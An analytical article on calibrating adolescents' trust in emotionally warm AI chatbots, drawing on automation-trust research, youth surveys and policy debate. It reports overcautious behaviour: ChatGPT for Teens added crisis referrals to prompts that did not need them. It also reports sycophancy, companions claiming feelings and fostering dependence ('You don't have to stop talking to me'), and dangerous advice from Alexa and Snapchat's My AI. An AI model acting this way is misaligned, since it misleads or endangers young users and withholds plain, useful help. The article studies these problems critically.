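# Calibrating adolescents' trust in emotionally warm AI chatbots

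## What it means for trust to match reliability

Trust calibration is the match between how far people trust a system and how reliably it does what they trust it to do. Psychologists and engineers developed the idea for autopilots, ships' navigation systems and factory controllers. It is now also applied to AI chatbots, programs that converse in ordinary language, and especially to their use by adolescents (people aged about 10 to 19). Many chatbots write with affection and reassurance, often under a human name. Some are companion chatbots, which people use for an ongoing social relationship, whether or not the maker intended this. Researchers, companies and lawmakers disagree about whether this warm manner leads young people to believe chatbots more than they should.

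Suppose a 13-year-old knocks her head at football practice on Thursday and still has a headache on Friday night, with a match the next morning. She doesn't want to ask her coach, who might drop her, so she asks a chatbot whether she can play. The reply opens with "I've got your back." She should sit out and see a doctor, but she has no easy way to tell whether the chatbot's advice is right, and she must decide how much to trust it. The friendly opening gives her no information about concussion, though it may well feel as if it does.

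*Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (Youth AI Safety Institute, 2026) reports that 73% of American 13-year-olds have used a chatbot, although the most popular products set 13 as their minimum age. Asking for advice is common too, at least among older adolescents. The polling company Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries between May and August 2026. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 82% had used AI to look up information, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. The sample of 15,925 people (Antipov, 2026, *Алгоритм выслушает, но не спасёт*) included adults but nobody under 15.

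A better American figure for mental health advice comes from *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026), which reports a November 2025 survey of a nationally representative sample of 1,009 people aged 12 to 21. Of these, 19.2% had asked a chatbot for such advice, up from 13.1% in a similar survey a year earlier, according to RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026). The overall figure probably overstates use among the youngest, because the odds of use were 3.65 times as high at 18 to 21 as at 12 to 14, after adjustment for other characteristics.

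Among those who had sought the advice, 91.7% called it somewhat or very helpful. This figure measures their impression of the advice, and the researchers warn that it may partly reflect sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy or sound advice. Users could rate advice highly because it was good or merely because it was pleasant. Telling the two apart requires measuring users' trust and the system's reliability separately.

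### What the study of automation contributes

The vocabulary for mismatches between trust and reliability comes from research on older machines. In 1997, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley named two such failures. Misuse is relying on automation inappropriately because the user has unknowingly broken an assumption the automation depends on to work properly. Disuse is rejecting what the automation can really do. Lee and See's review of the field, *Trust in Automation* (2004), opens with examples of both. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take manual control even as it crashed the plane. When the navigation system on the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers that would have helped them.

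Lee and See treat trust as an attitude that comes before behaviors such as misuse and disuse. They define it as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". Someone who can check an answer at a glance doesn't need to trust it, and someone who loses nothing if the answer is wrong isn't vulnerable. The girl with the headache is both uncertain and vulnerable.

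Lee and See link trust to action through a sequence taken from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein: beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude, and reliance is the behaviour, such as accepting an answer or acting on it, with or without checking. Trust and reliance don't always match. An operator may trust a controller but have no time to switch it on. A teenager may completely believe a chatbot but be prevented by her mother from following its advice, or she may doubt the advice and follow it anyway because it is late at night and she has nobody else to ask. Researchers therefore can't determine what young people do with wrong answers from a questionnaire about trust, or how much they trust a chatbot from a record of their behaviour. In many disputes about warm chatbots, people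 use evidence about one to draw conclusions about the other.

Lee and See describe the fit between trust and a system's real capabilities in three ways.

Calibration is the overall correspondence between a user's trust and a system's capabilities. Trust that exceeds those capabilities is overtrust, which tends to lead to misuse, and trust that falls short of them is distrust, which tends to lead to disuse. Writing about highly automated driving in *The more you know*, Kraus (2019) strictly defines the ideal as trust that corresponds exactly with the system's objective capabilities and actual performance. Few people will ever meet that standard for anything. It is useful mainly because it shows whether someone trusts a system too much or too little, and because it rules out the idea that more trust, or less trust, is always better.

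Resolution is how precisely a user's trust reflects differences in capability. A user with poor resolution is about as confident in a system that is nearly always right as in one that is often wrong. That user's trust can still be well calibrated on average by luck.

Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular part or function of a system, which Lee and See call functional specificity, or to a particular time, which they call temporal specificity. A chatbot that is excellent at algebra may have no information about a particular school's rules for head injuries. A user whose trust has high functional specificity will rely on the chatbot for algebra but call the school about the rules.

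Lee and See name three kinds of information about a system that can support a person's trust in it: performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the system does and how well it has done it so far. Process is how the system works and whether that suits the task. Purpose is what its designers built it to do. An airline pilot has a good deal of all three, from hours of flying with the autopilot, training in how it works, and a manual that describes what it is for.

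An adolescent using a chatbot has much less to go on. She can judge its performance only when she later learns the truth, which happens quickly with a maths exercise and perhaps never with advice about a friendship. Even specialists find the process obscure. She has to judge its purpose mostly from the chatbot's own language, and "I've got your back" suggests that it exists for her benefit. The company may sincerely want that, but it also wants her to come back tomorrow, and she can't tell from the sentence which aim shaped it.

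Trusting a system involves more than adding up evidence. In Lee and See's account, trust depends on how analytic, analogical and affective processes interact. The analytic process is reasoning from what one knows about the system. The analogical process bases trust on similar cases and reputation, as when a teenager trusts a chatbot because her sister uses it. The affective process is feeling. A person can feel at ease with an adviser before having any reason to think the adviser is good, and that feeling can influence later judgements. If warm language changes trust without changing what the user knows about the chatbot's performance, it most likely does so through the affective process.

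Long before today's chatbots, Lee and See had evidence that wording alone can change how willing people are to accept software. They cite work by Clifford Nass and Kwan Min Lee in which dominant users tended to prefer computers that used phrases like "You should definitely do this" and submissive users tended to prefer ones that used "Perhaps you should do this," though neither phrase indicates whether the advice is good.

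### Warmth as evidence of the wrong thing

Social psychologists often describe people as judging one another on two dimensions, warmth and competence, a scheme closely associated with Susan Fiske, Amy Cuddy and Peter Glick. Judgements of warmth are about a person's intentions, such as whether they are friendly and mean well, while judgements of competence are about their ability. Someone can rate high on one and low on the other, as with a kind but inept doctor or a brilliant swindler.

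A chatbot's warmth is the quality of its language that leads people to infer friendliness and good intentions. Warmth often occurs with anthropomorphic cues, which are features that suggest a human, such as a name, a voice, the word "I" or a claim to feel. Anthropomorphism is the user's attribution of human traits to the system in response to these cues. A persona is the stable character that a chatbot presents across a conversation. These can vary separately. For example, a chatbot can have a name and a brusque persona, or use kind wording while reminding the user that it is software. Experiments that change several of them at once can't show which one caused an effect.

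The suspected mechanism is that users take warm language, which is some evidence of good intentions, as evidence of accuracy too. Among people, this inference is fairly reasonable. A friend who cares about the girl will think before answering, will admit to not knowing, and has no motive to mislead her. Those good intentions improve the friend's advice, within the limits of what the friend knows.

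The connection between tone and knowledge is much weaker in a chatbot, because a developer can change the tone with a few lines of instruction without changing the system's medical knowledge. In *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust*, Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem (2026) make the general point that features other than capability, such as interface design, affect trust. They adopt Liao and Sundar's distinction between warranted and unwarranted cues to trustworthiness. A link to a hospital's page on concussion would be a warranted cue if the page supports the answer. An affectionate opening may be appropriate as comfort, but it is an unwarranted cue to accuracy. It could even be a sign of lower accuracy, since researchers have found that some models became less accurate when trained to be warmer.

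Still, the mechanism is a hypothesis, and there are decent reasons to doubt that it always operates. Even among people, warmth doesn't reliably raise impressions of competence. Research on stereotypes has famously found that many people see the elderly as kind but not very capable. Teenagers might see a gushing chatbot the same way, and many may not treat it as a social partner at all. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's survey, only 11% of teenage users enjoyed AI "a lot", and one explanation the institute offers is that young people use it like a search engine or word processor. Someone who uses a chatbot that way may skim past the kind words.

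Adolescents' beliefs about how AI works also matter. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) surveyed 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17. Only 35% correctly rejected the statement that AI can tell true things from false ones. This is a blunt test, because a system that answers most questions correctly does separate true from false to some degree, and children who agreed may have meant only that. Still, the result suggests that many young users start with a generous view of AI's accuracy, before a chatbot's warmth has any effect. Just 51% had heard from their school or a teacher how to judge whether information from AI is accurate.

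### Counting right and wrong acceptances

To test the mechanism one needs quantities that an experiment can count. Suppose that each answer is either right or wrong and that the user either accepts or rejects it. The reliability of the system is then the proportion of its answers that are right. Three conditional probabilities describe the user:

- Overreliance = P(accept | wrong), the chance that the user accepts an answer, given that it is wrong.
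- Underreliance = P(reject | right), the chance that the user rejects an answer, given that it is right.
- Discrimination = P(accept | right) − P(accept | wrong), which is the same as 1 − underreliance − overreliance.

Discrimination is 1 for a user who accepts every right answer and no wrong ones. It is 0 for a user who accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, whether they believe everything, believe nothing or decide at random. Discrimination is the closest measure in these data to what Lee and See call resolution.

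This example is invented to show how the quantities behave. A chatbot answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. With a plain voice, a user accepts 72 of the right answers and 8 of the wrong ones. With a warm voice, the same user accepts 76 right answers and 14 wrong ones. In the last column, the warm chatbot is also less accurate, with 73 right answers, but the user still accepts right and wrong answers at the warm-voice rates.

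| | Plain voice | Warm voice | Warm voice, less accurate system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right / wrong answers | 80 / 20 | 80 / 20 | 73 / 27 |
| Right answers accepted | 72 | 76 | about 69 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 8 | 14 | about 19 |
| Share of all answers accepted | 80% | 90% | about 88% |
| Overreliance | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Underreliance | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Discrimination | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

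In the plain-voice column, the user accepts 80% of the answers from a system that is right 80% of the time. Calibration is perfect by the crudest standard, yet the user accepts 8 wrong answers and rejects 8 right ones. When the number of accepted answers equals the number of right answers, the user accepts one wrong answer for every right answer they reject, so some errors get through unless discrimination is complete. A user with no discrimination, who accepted 80% of answers at random, would match the system's reliability just as well but accept 16 wrong answers. A study that reports only how often people accept a chatbot's answers therefore doesn't show how well they tell right answers from wrong ones.

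The warm voice makes the user more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Acceptance of right answers rises only from 0.90 to 0.95, because it had little room to rise, while acceptance of wrong answers rises from 0.40 to 0.70, so discrimination halves. Her total number of good decisions, counting right answers accepted and wrong answers rejected, falls only from 84 to 82. Whether the difference between the voices matters depends on how much harm a mistake can do. It hardly matters for quiz questions. But if the questions are about playing football with a head injury, believing a wrong "yes" is far worse than doubting a right one, so accepting 14 wrong answers with the warm voice is much worse than accepting 8 with the plain one.

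The last column shows how the two possible effects of warmth compound. If the system makes seven more errors, the user accepts about 3 of them in the plain voice, where she catches 60% of errors, and about 5 in the warm voice, where she catches only 30%. With both effects, she accepts about 19 wrong answers instead of 8, and of all the answers she accepts, more than one in five is wrong. An experiment that varies the tone but holds the answers constant would miss the effect on the system's accuracy, while a test without human users would miss the effect on how many errors they catch.

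More trust could also be an improvement. A boy who is very suspicious of chatbots might accept only 40 of the 80 right answers, along with 8 of the 20 wrong ones. If a friendlier voice got him to accept 72 right answers and still only 8 wrong ones, his discrimination would rise from 0.10 to 0.50. We can't tell from the definitions which of these cases is typical.

They also don't show where a user's discrimination comes from. Sometimes she knows enough to spot a mistake, or the answer contradicts itself, but often she can only find a mistake by checking. Degachi and colleagues cite research by Kim and others in which people relied on answers more appropriately when they clicked on the sources, and they note that few people click. If reassurance makes checking seem unnecessary or a bit rude, a warm voice could lower discrimination without making any single answer look more plausible.

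### Trust in facts, advice, secrecy and promises

The example covers only questions with right answers, but much of what adolescents bring to chatbots has no right answer. Trust is always in something specific, and a chatbot that speaks warmly encourages users to trust several things about it at once. These can differ in reliability, so a user can judge one correctly and badly misjudge another.

Reliability is easiest to measure for factual answers, because someone with an answer key can count the errors separately for algebra, medicine and bus times. Health questions are common among young users. In Common Sense Media's survey of 9-to-17-year-olds, 57% of those who use AI had asked it for information or advice about their health or body. Of all those surveyed, 12% said they would turn to a chatbot before an adult on such matters, as did 27% of daily users.

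Advice can be checked against known correct answers only partly, if at all. Its reliability is how often following it would serve the user, which depends on facts about the user that the system may not have. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) quotes a 15-year-old in Texas who was so afraid of failing a chemistry test that he kept asking ChatGPT, "Will I be OK? Will my GPA still be fine?" The GPA question is arithmetic that requires his grades and the weight of the test. The other question is a request for comfort. A warm "You'll be fine" would comfort him well enough, but he could easily also take it as a forecast, which may be false.

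Trust in a chatbot's confidentiality should depend mainly on the company's rules for storing conversations, its security and its obligations to courts and parents, and hardly at all on the model. In the same Common Sense Media survey, 71% knew that chatbots may use what people tell them for training, so young users seem better informed about this than about accuracy. But they may not act on that knowledge at a bad moment. Of the young people in McBain and colleagues' survey who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, 63.3% had told nobody about it. The company can still keep a copy of a conversation that a user's parents don't know about.

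Help in a crisis is different again, because a chatbot's average performance is weak evidence of how well it handles one. Suppose one message in a thousand comes from someone in danger. A system that answered the other 999 perfectly but failed every emergency would still be 99.9% accurate. Users can't learn about this failure from ordinary experience either, since weeks of good homework help are evidence only about homework help. If the girl's headache gets much worse at midnight and she begins to vomit, the reply needs to send her to wake a parent and get emergency care, and she can't tell from her past conversations with the chatbot whether it would.

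A chatbot that gives accurate answers may still be unable to keep a promise such as "I'll always be here for you," because that depends on servers, prices, lawsuits and executives' decisions. Promises of support, together with first-person emotion and affection, make up what researchers call a relational style. In an experiment, adolescents read transcripts in this style and in a transparent style, which is supportive but informational and states that the system is not human and has no feelings. Character.AI, a service on which users talk with invented characters, was the most popular companion platform among teenagers. Robb notes in *AI Companions* that it banned open-ended chat for minors in November 2025, after lawsuits that alleged links to teenagers' suicides. The company may have been right to do so, but any character that had promised a 15-year-old to stay could not keep that promise.

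## Three positions on warm chatbots and young users

A company could do one of three things about a chatbot character that promises a 15-year-old that it will stay. It could remove the character's affection, keep the affection and improve the character's answers and parental controls, or let the character be kind but prevent it from making promises. Each option has serious advocates, most of whom qualify their views more than their opponents tend to notice.

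### Take the human-like warmth away

Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates media and technology for families, is the best-known advocate of keeping young people away from affectionate chatbots. It worked with a mental health laboratory at Stanford to test companion services including Character.AI, Nomi and Replika. Its *AI Companions Decoded* (2025) recommends that nobody under 18 use them, that developers check ages with something more reliable than the user's word, and that reviewers look for emotional manipulation as well as forbidden topics. One of its reasons is that the companions routinely claimed to be real and to have emotions, despite disclaimers. Pluribus News' *Safety group to legislators ban companion chatbots for kids* reported that Robbie Torney, who directed the group's AI programs, wanted legislators to ban minors from using companions.

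The group objects to particular products. Common Sense Media's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* repeats the recommendation but judges companions "at least in their current form", which leaves open the possibility that a better one would be acceptable. The ratings in Common Sense Media's *Youth AI Safety Institute* also range from moderate risk for Claude to unacceptable for Grok.

Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), a test of the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI launched for 13-to-17-year-olds in August 2026, adds an argument about development. Teenagers are learning to tolerate disagreement, risk disappointment and get on with people who have moods and limits of their own. A companion that is "endlessly warm, always available, and never tired, busy, or hurt" gives them no practice at this, and an isolated or anxious teenager will find it easier to turn to than a person. This argument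 is about what teenagers practise, so experiments on whether a chatbot's answers are right could not refute it.

In *Mirages*, Abercrombie, Cercas Curry and colleagues (2023) make the argument about belief, drawing on research suggesting that people treat machines as human mostly without thinking about it. A user who thanks a chatbot is usually responding automatically to its name, its "I" and its sympathy, rather than acting on a considered belief that it has feelings. They cite a theory from the psychologist Nicholas Epley and colleagues that people see things as human by default and correct themselves as they learn more, which may be why the tendency is strongest in childhood. If that is right, developers have a reason to change the chatbot as well as educate the user, because the response comes before the knowledge that would correct it. They also cite Chiesurin and colleagues, who found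 that excessively natural-sounding answers can give people unjustified trust in their factual content.

Their remedy would remove more human-like language than many users would expect. In their example, a user asks a chatbot whether it loves the feeling of sun on its skin, and it replies that it has no physical form or personal experiences. This is true, but the chatbot still says "I" and claims to understand why people enjoy the sun. Their rewritten version removes the "I" and replaces the claim to understand with a remark about what the training data suggests. They object only to gratuitous human features, though, and they think context decides which features are gratuitous. Someone who shouts at a robot vacuum cleaner worries them much less than a chatbot that its maker sells as "empathetic".

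Experienced adults make this kind of mistake too. *Anthropomorphism Is Breaking Our Ability to Judge AI* (Ball, 2026) describes how, after the chatbot Grok generated a sexualised image of young girls, major news organisations reported Grok's apology as if the company xAI had issued it. A user had asked Grok for a "heartfelt apology", and the reply contained no real information about what had gone wrong. If specialist reporters can make that error, a 13-year-old surely can. But the reporters made it largely because they were expecting a corporate statement and the text looked like one, so the episode is better evidence about human-like language in general than about affection.

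Nomisha Kurian, who studied child wellbeing at Cambridge, applies the argument to children. The University of Cambridge's *AI Chatbots have shown they have an 'empathy gap'* summarises her case that a chatbot may sound sympathetic and still respond badly to what a child means, particularly because children often phrase things unusually and confide more readily than adults. Its friendly design encourages them to trust it anyway. In two of her examples, Amazon's Alexa told a 10-year-old in 2021 to touch a live electrical plug with a coin, and Snapchat's My AI gave adult researchers posing as a 13-year-old girl advice on losing her virginity to a 31-year-old.

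Those answers were dangerous, but the examples don't show that a cooler tone would have made a child less likely to act on them. Kurian also doesn't call for removing the warmth. She thinks a human-sounding chatbot can be more useful, and she says that "the question is not about banning children from using AI". She offers 28 questions that developers, teachers and parents can use to judge whether a product is safe.

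People who want more than a checklist point to the business model. Brookings' *From bans to recalls* (2026) describes human-like presentation and flattery as strategies companies use to make people emotionally dependent and so keep them using their products. A filter for dangerous content doesn't address those strategies. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposes a setting, milder than a ban, that would let a chatbot give information but prevent it from expressing emotions, forming bonds or promising loyalty. With that setting on, the girl with the headache could still ask about concussion, but the chatbot couldn't open its answer with "I've got your back."

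### Look for the fault elsewhere

*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) argues the opposite case for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank. Ambrose accepts that suicides and other harms show that regulation is clearly needed, but thinks many of the bills now before legislators target the wrong things.

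The main argument against a ban is that it would cut young people off from support they may not find elsewhere. Shortages of mental health professionals affect more than 122 million Americans, and cost or stigma keeps others from getting care. A lonely teenager can talk to a companion chatbot when no friend or relative is available, or when the adults she trusts wouldn't know how to handle the conversation. Some adolescents also want to ask about their sexuality or health in private because they would feel unsafe raising these subjects at home. A ban would also force services to check the ages of adults.

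The value of this access depends on the quality of the support. When Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI through teenage accounts, it found failures across conditions, from anxiety to psychosis, that together affect about 20% of young people. Torney concluded that using AI for mental health support isn't safe for young people. Ambrose would raise the standard, for example by having licensed therapists help develop and review mental health chatbots, as one Utah bill requires.

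Ambrose also defends the affirming manner itself, arguing that sycophancy is hard to define. One user may hear flattery where another hears good manners, and a law against it might catch a chatbot that says "please" and "thank you". Ambrose cites a study in *Science* that found people preferred sycophantic models even when the models gave bad advice, and takes this as proof that users will most enjoy affirming language in a safe system. The point about definition is good, and anyone who drafts a rule has to answer it. The argument from the study is much weaker. Critics of warm chatbots fear exactly this preference for pleasant advisers who are wrong, so the study supports their case at least as much as Ambrose's.

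Ambrose points out that attachment to someone who can't return it is nothing new. Children love Elmo, adults follow Taylor Swift, and these one-sided relationships can help young people work out who they are. This is a fair reply to the view that such attachment is always unhealthy. But it doesn't help much with misplaced trust in advice, because Elmo, unlike a chatbot, can't answer a particular child's question about her headache.

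Ambrose concedes that some emotional design is harmful, such as a companion that becomes "sad" or "emotionally distant" when a user fails to log in, and proposes giving parents controls, including one that restricts sycophantic language. Common Sense Media disagrees partly on practical grounds. Torney and Radesky, in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, say that experience with social media has already shown that parental controls don't help most families, because people don't understand them or don't adopt them. Children and Screens' *AI Social Companions and Youth* likewise tells parents not to rely on such controls and to consider prohibiting companions.

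Defenders of warmth can cite *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025), which found that more human-like design made a chatbot seem more human without raising trust overall. The researchers suggest that people trust a system when they think it is competent and shares their goals, and that the human-like features changed neither judgement. If so, legislators will not reduce trust by restricting first names and emojis. Effects also varied by culture, with some features raising self-reported trust in Brazil and others lowering it in Japan. The researchers therefore reject "blanket restrictions or permissions" and want rules that take account of the use, the system's real capabilities and the people using it.

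These conclusions offer only limited support for warm chatbots. Participants chatted about everyday matters such as food, and the researchers warn that trust may work differently when someone wants medical advice or support in a crisis. They also list children among the groups that may need particular attention in future research. All four researchers did the work at Google Research, and Google makes chatbots. This is a potential conflict of interest, though it doesn't make the findings wrong.

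It is still uncertain whether warm chatbots help lonely adolescents. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, Julian De Freitas and colleagues reported that adults felt less lonely after talking to a companion chatbot, about as much as if they had talked to another person. In *Is generative artificial intelligence becoming addictive?*, Danish high-school students who used chatbots for friend-like conversations reported more loneliness and less social support than non-users. Lonely students may be more likely to seek out chatbots, so the Danish comparison can't show that chatbots made anyone lonely. The experiment with adults was short, and we can't infer from it how a year of such conversations affects a 14-year-old.

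*The adaptive ecological trap*, a study of adolescents' dependence on AI, discusses a theory that would fit the Danish pattern. Heavy use may be an attempt to make up for social and emotional needs that the rest of a young person's life doesn't meet, so it needn't come from an addictive product. Removing the chatbot's warmth would then leave her with the same needs and one fewer way of meeting them, although it might also push her towards better ways.

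Ambrose rejects the word "addiction", and the research so far gives some grounds for that. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of work on problematic AI use, describes reports of people who feel incomplete when they can't reach an AI system. People say similar things about their phones, and the feeling isn't a diagnosis. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* discusses Reddit users who wrote of grief, anger and loss after the companion app Replika removed erotic role play. Those reactions resemble withdrawal, even if they don't amount to a clinical condition.

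Both sides can cite the Replika case. Users' grief suggests an attachment strong enough to worry about, but it also shows that taking a warm chatbot away can hurt people attached to it. The grief came from forum users who had lost an erotic feature, so it is a poor guide to how a 13-year-old would relate to a homework helper she likes.

Too much suspicion is also harmful, because a teenager who learns from a cold manner and constant warnings to discount whatever a chatbot tells her will discount its correct answers too. Ambrose expects warning labels to end up like cookie banners, which most people click through without reading. Common Sense Media found that ChatGPT for Teens offered a crisis resource in response to 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD, although the group's experts thought none of them needed one. A teenager who sees many needless referrals may have stopped reading them by the time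 she needs one.

### Keep the kindness and make it honest

Some people think chatbots could be kind in much the same way as a hospital leaflet, which can acknowledge that an operation is frightening without making patients think the leaflet is worried about them. These chatbots would keep considerate language, drop claims to feel, promises of devotion and flattery, and be open about what they don't know. To the girl with the headache, such a chatbot might write, "That's rotten luck the night before a match. A headache that lasts into the next day can mean concussion. Nobody can tell from a chat, so don't play until a doctor has seen you."

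Displays of empathy can help technology serve people's needs, but they can also deceive and exploit people (Cuadra, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which is a reason to want this kind of compromise. OpenAI aims for roughly this compromise with its teenage users. It wanted ChatGPT for Teens to seem personal without blurring "the line between a useful tool and a human relationship" (quoted in Torney and Radesky), and its rules for users under 18 forbid the chatbot from implying that it has feelings. Teenagers can still turn up its warmth and enthusiasm in the settings.

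The American Psychological Association's advice is consistent with this position but doesn't quite endorse it. In its June 2025 health advisory on AI and adolescents, the association asked for safeguards and healthy boundaries around simulated relationships. According to Ambrose, it also calls AI literacy an "imperative" skill for young people, which should cover the harm that unhealthy emotional connections can do. Prinstein (2025), testifying for the association before a US Senate committee, insisted more sharply that young people must not be the targets of "a sweeping experiment in chatbot deployment". None of this settles whether kind wording is harmless once chatbots stop claiming to feel, since someone who wanted to remove warmth completely could agree with all of it.

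*Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Yuan Sun and Ting Wang, 2025) reports an experiment with 224 participants that separately varied whether a chatbot was friendly and whether it adapted its answers to match the user's opinions. Agreeing with users lowered their trust in the friendly chatbot, because it seemed less authentic, but raised their trust in the less friendly one. The experiment therefore supports a weaker case for honest warmth than the title suggests.

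This shows that a developer can separate friendliness from flattery, as honest warmth requires. It also suggests that removing warmth may not be enough, since users may trust a cool chatbot more when it flatters them. But Sun and Wang measured whether people trusted the chatbot, so their results don't show whether it deserved that trust.

Honest wording may not be enough if teenagers respond to a chatbot's tone whatever it says about itself. Torney and Radesky think that a warm, customisable voice "can have real emotional resonance for a teenage brain" whatever the model's instructions. Kurian also thinks a child will struggle to keep in mind that something that sounds human may be unable to form an emotional bond. If they are right, a chatbot could disclaim feelings in every conversation and teenagers could still trust it as they would a friend.

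Abercrombie and colleagues point out that expressing uncertainty with a phrase like "I'm not sure but..." makes a chatbot seem more human. The phrase may therefore help a user judge the answer but mislead her about what is giving it. A developer could have the chatbot write "the evidence on this is mixed" instead, which would make it slightly less friendly. Removing "I" entirely would be much harder. Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology, told Ball that most training text is in the first person, so a chatbot that never used "I" would have to learn from sources like encyclopedias.

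Companies may also fail to follow their own rules. Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT with 168 prompts, using accounts registered to a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old, before and after OpenAI launched the teen version with its stricter rules. Most answers were functionally identical. When a tester asked for its favourite colour, ChatGPT answered "probably deep blue". When a tester said that friends thought they talked to it too much, it acknowledged the concern but added, "You don't have to stop talking to me." It reliably suggested talking to a trusted adult when the risk came from another person, such as a stranger online, but rarely did so when the risk was the teenager's attachment to ChatGPT.

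OpenAI disputes the assessment and says the testing didn't reflect how its safeguards work, according to Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026). Common Sense Media acknowledges that it didn't calculate how far its raters agreed, which is a weakness when so much depends on judgement. The group objects to both "I'm glad you told me" and "that sounds upsetting" as language that implies feelings. "I'm glad" does literally claim a feeling, but "that sounds upsetting" is arguably the sort of sympathy that advocates of honest warmth want to keep, and they will need to say where they draw the line.

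### Disagreements about values

No amount of evidence would settle all of this dispute. If everyone accepted that, out of 1,000 teenagers who used a warm companion, 100 felt less lonely and one followed dangerous advice that she would have questioned in a plainer voice, Common Sense Media would probably still call the product unacceptable. It rates each harm by how severe and how likely it is instead of averaging its scores, and it treats some severe harms as "Red Lines". Ambrose would probably give more weight to the 100 who felt less lonely, and to the adults who would have to prove their age if a law kept teenagers out. They would agree on the facts but disagree about how much access to give up for protection.

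They would also disagree about who should decide. Ambrose prefers parents, who know how mature their own child is. This works better at 13 than at 17, which Ambrose acknowledges when opposing a bill that would have companies keep logs of children's conversations. Ambrose argues that older adolescents need some independence from their parents and that not every parent can be trusted with the logs.

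Honesty and comfort can conflict in a similar way. Suppose a chatbot tells a boy "I care about you", and this helps him sleep without ever leading him to accept a wrong answer. Abercrombie and colleagues would presumably still object to the "pseudo-empathy", because the system can't feel what it expresses. Someone who put comfort first could reply that the boy knows what he is talking to, and that people have always taken comfort from dolls and novels. Advocates of honest warmth choose honesty here, and hope that kind words without the claim to care will comfort him nearly as well. Studies could test whether they do, but how much comfort to give up for honesty is a question of values.

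People easily let their values decide what they believe about the effects of warm chatbots. Someone who finds simulated affection distasteful will be tempted to believe that it misleads users, and someone who dislikes bans will be tempted to doubt that it does.

### Four factual questions

The three positions depend on different findings about whether a warm manner makes people rely on wrong answers. The case for removing warmth because it misleads users depends on warmth having this effect. It also depends on warmth lowering discrimination, the gap between how often users accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones, because if users mostly accepted more right answers, that would be an improvement. The case for keeping warmth depends on it having little effect, or that helpful one. The case for honest warmth depends on claims to feel, promises and flattery increasing reliance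 on wrong answers, while kind wording alone does not.

*Does warmth make the system itself less reliable?* If it does, the case for removing warmth is stronger, though that case could stand even if it doesn't. Defenders of warmth need the answer to be no, or at least need evidence that developers can repair the damage while keeping the tone. Advocates of honest warmth need the same, because a chatbot that was honest about having no feelings but wrong about concussion would be of little use to the girl.

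*Are adolescents more easily misled than adults?* A rule that applies only to people under 18 needs a reason for the age limit. If adults are just as easily misled, the argument from misplaced trust applies to them too, and the age limit needs another reason, such as the social skills that teenagers are still learning. Defenders of warm chatbots need the difference to be small, or to be found mainly in a minority of vulnerable young people whom parents and targeted safeguards can reach. Honest warmth works only if adolescents can understand a statement that the chatbot has no feelings and take it into account when deciding whether to believe an answer.

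*Which design changes bring trust closer to reliability?* The case for removing warmth depends on a plainer chatbot helping young users catch errors without making them reject good advice. The case for keeping it depends on better answers, parental controls and AI literacy closing the gap between trust and reliability without a change in tone. The case for honest warmth depends on a transparent style reducing misplaced trust, and on teenagers continuing to use a chatbot that has it. If the loneliest teenagers left for a more affectionate service with worse answers, the change would mainly help those who needed it least.

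## Whether a warm manner makes people rely on wrong answers

Studies of warmth measure how much people like a chatbot, how much they say they trust it, or how much they rely on its answers, but rarely all three. Almost all the participants have been adults, though in some studies many were barely out of their teens.

The question is older than today's chatbots. *Believing Anthropomorphism* (Cohn and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2014 experiment by Adam Waytz and colleagues in which people "drove" a self-driving car. They trusted the car more when it had a name, Iris, and a recorded human voice. In 2016, Ewart de Visser and colleagues reported that when a computer adviser's answers got worse, people lost trust in it more slowly if it seemed more human. Losing trust slowly would be useful when an adviser that is usually right makes one mistake, but it keeps people following bad advice for longer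 if the adviser has become unreliable.

### Liking and stated trust

Warmth makes people like a chatbot more. *Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes two Italian experiments by Alessia Telari and colleagues. In one, 163 people chatted for eight minutes with a chatbot that was warm and empathetic, strictly factual, or on its default settings. Those with the warm version felt closer to it, enjoyed the conversation more and thought it more capable of emotion. In the other, the chatbot asked 158 people either small-talk or personal questions, and its tone affected how close they felt to it more than the depth of its questions did. Participants in these experiments didn't have to decide whether an answer was right, so the results are evidence only about liking.

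Stated trust depends much more on how competent the chatbot seems than on how warm it seems. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026), 115 people with an average age of 21 talked to versions of Google's Gemini 2.0 about biology, American history, healthy living or relationships. For about half of them, the researchers set the chatbot's warmth and competence separately to a minimal, medium or maximal level. Going from minimal to maximal competence raised trust by 2.3 points on a seven-point scale. The same change in warmth raised it by 0.6 points, nearly all of it between minimal and medium.

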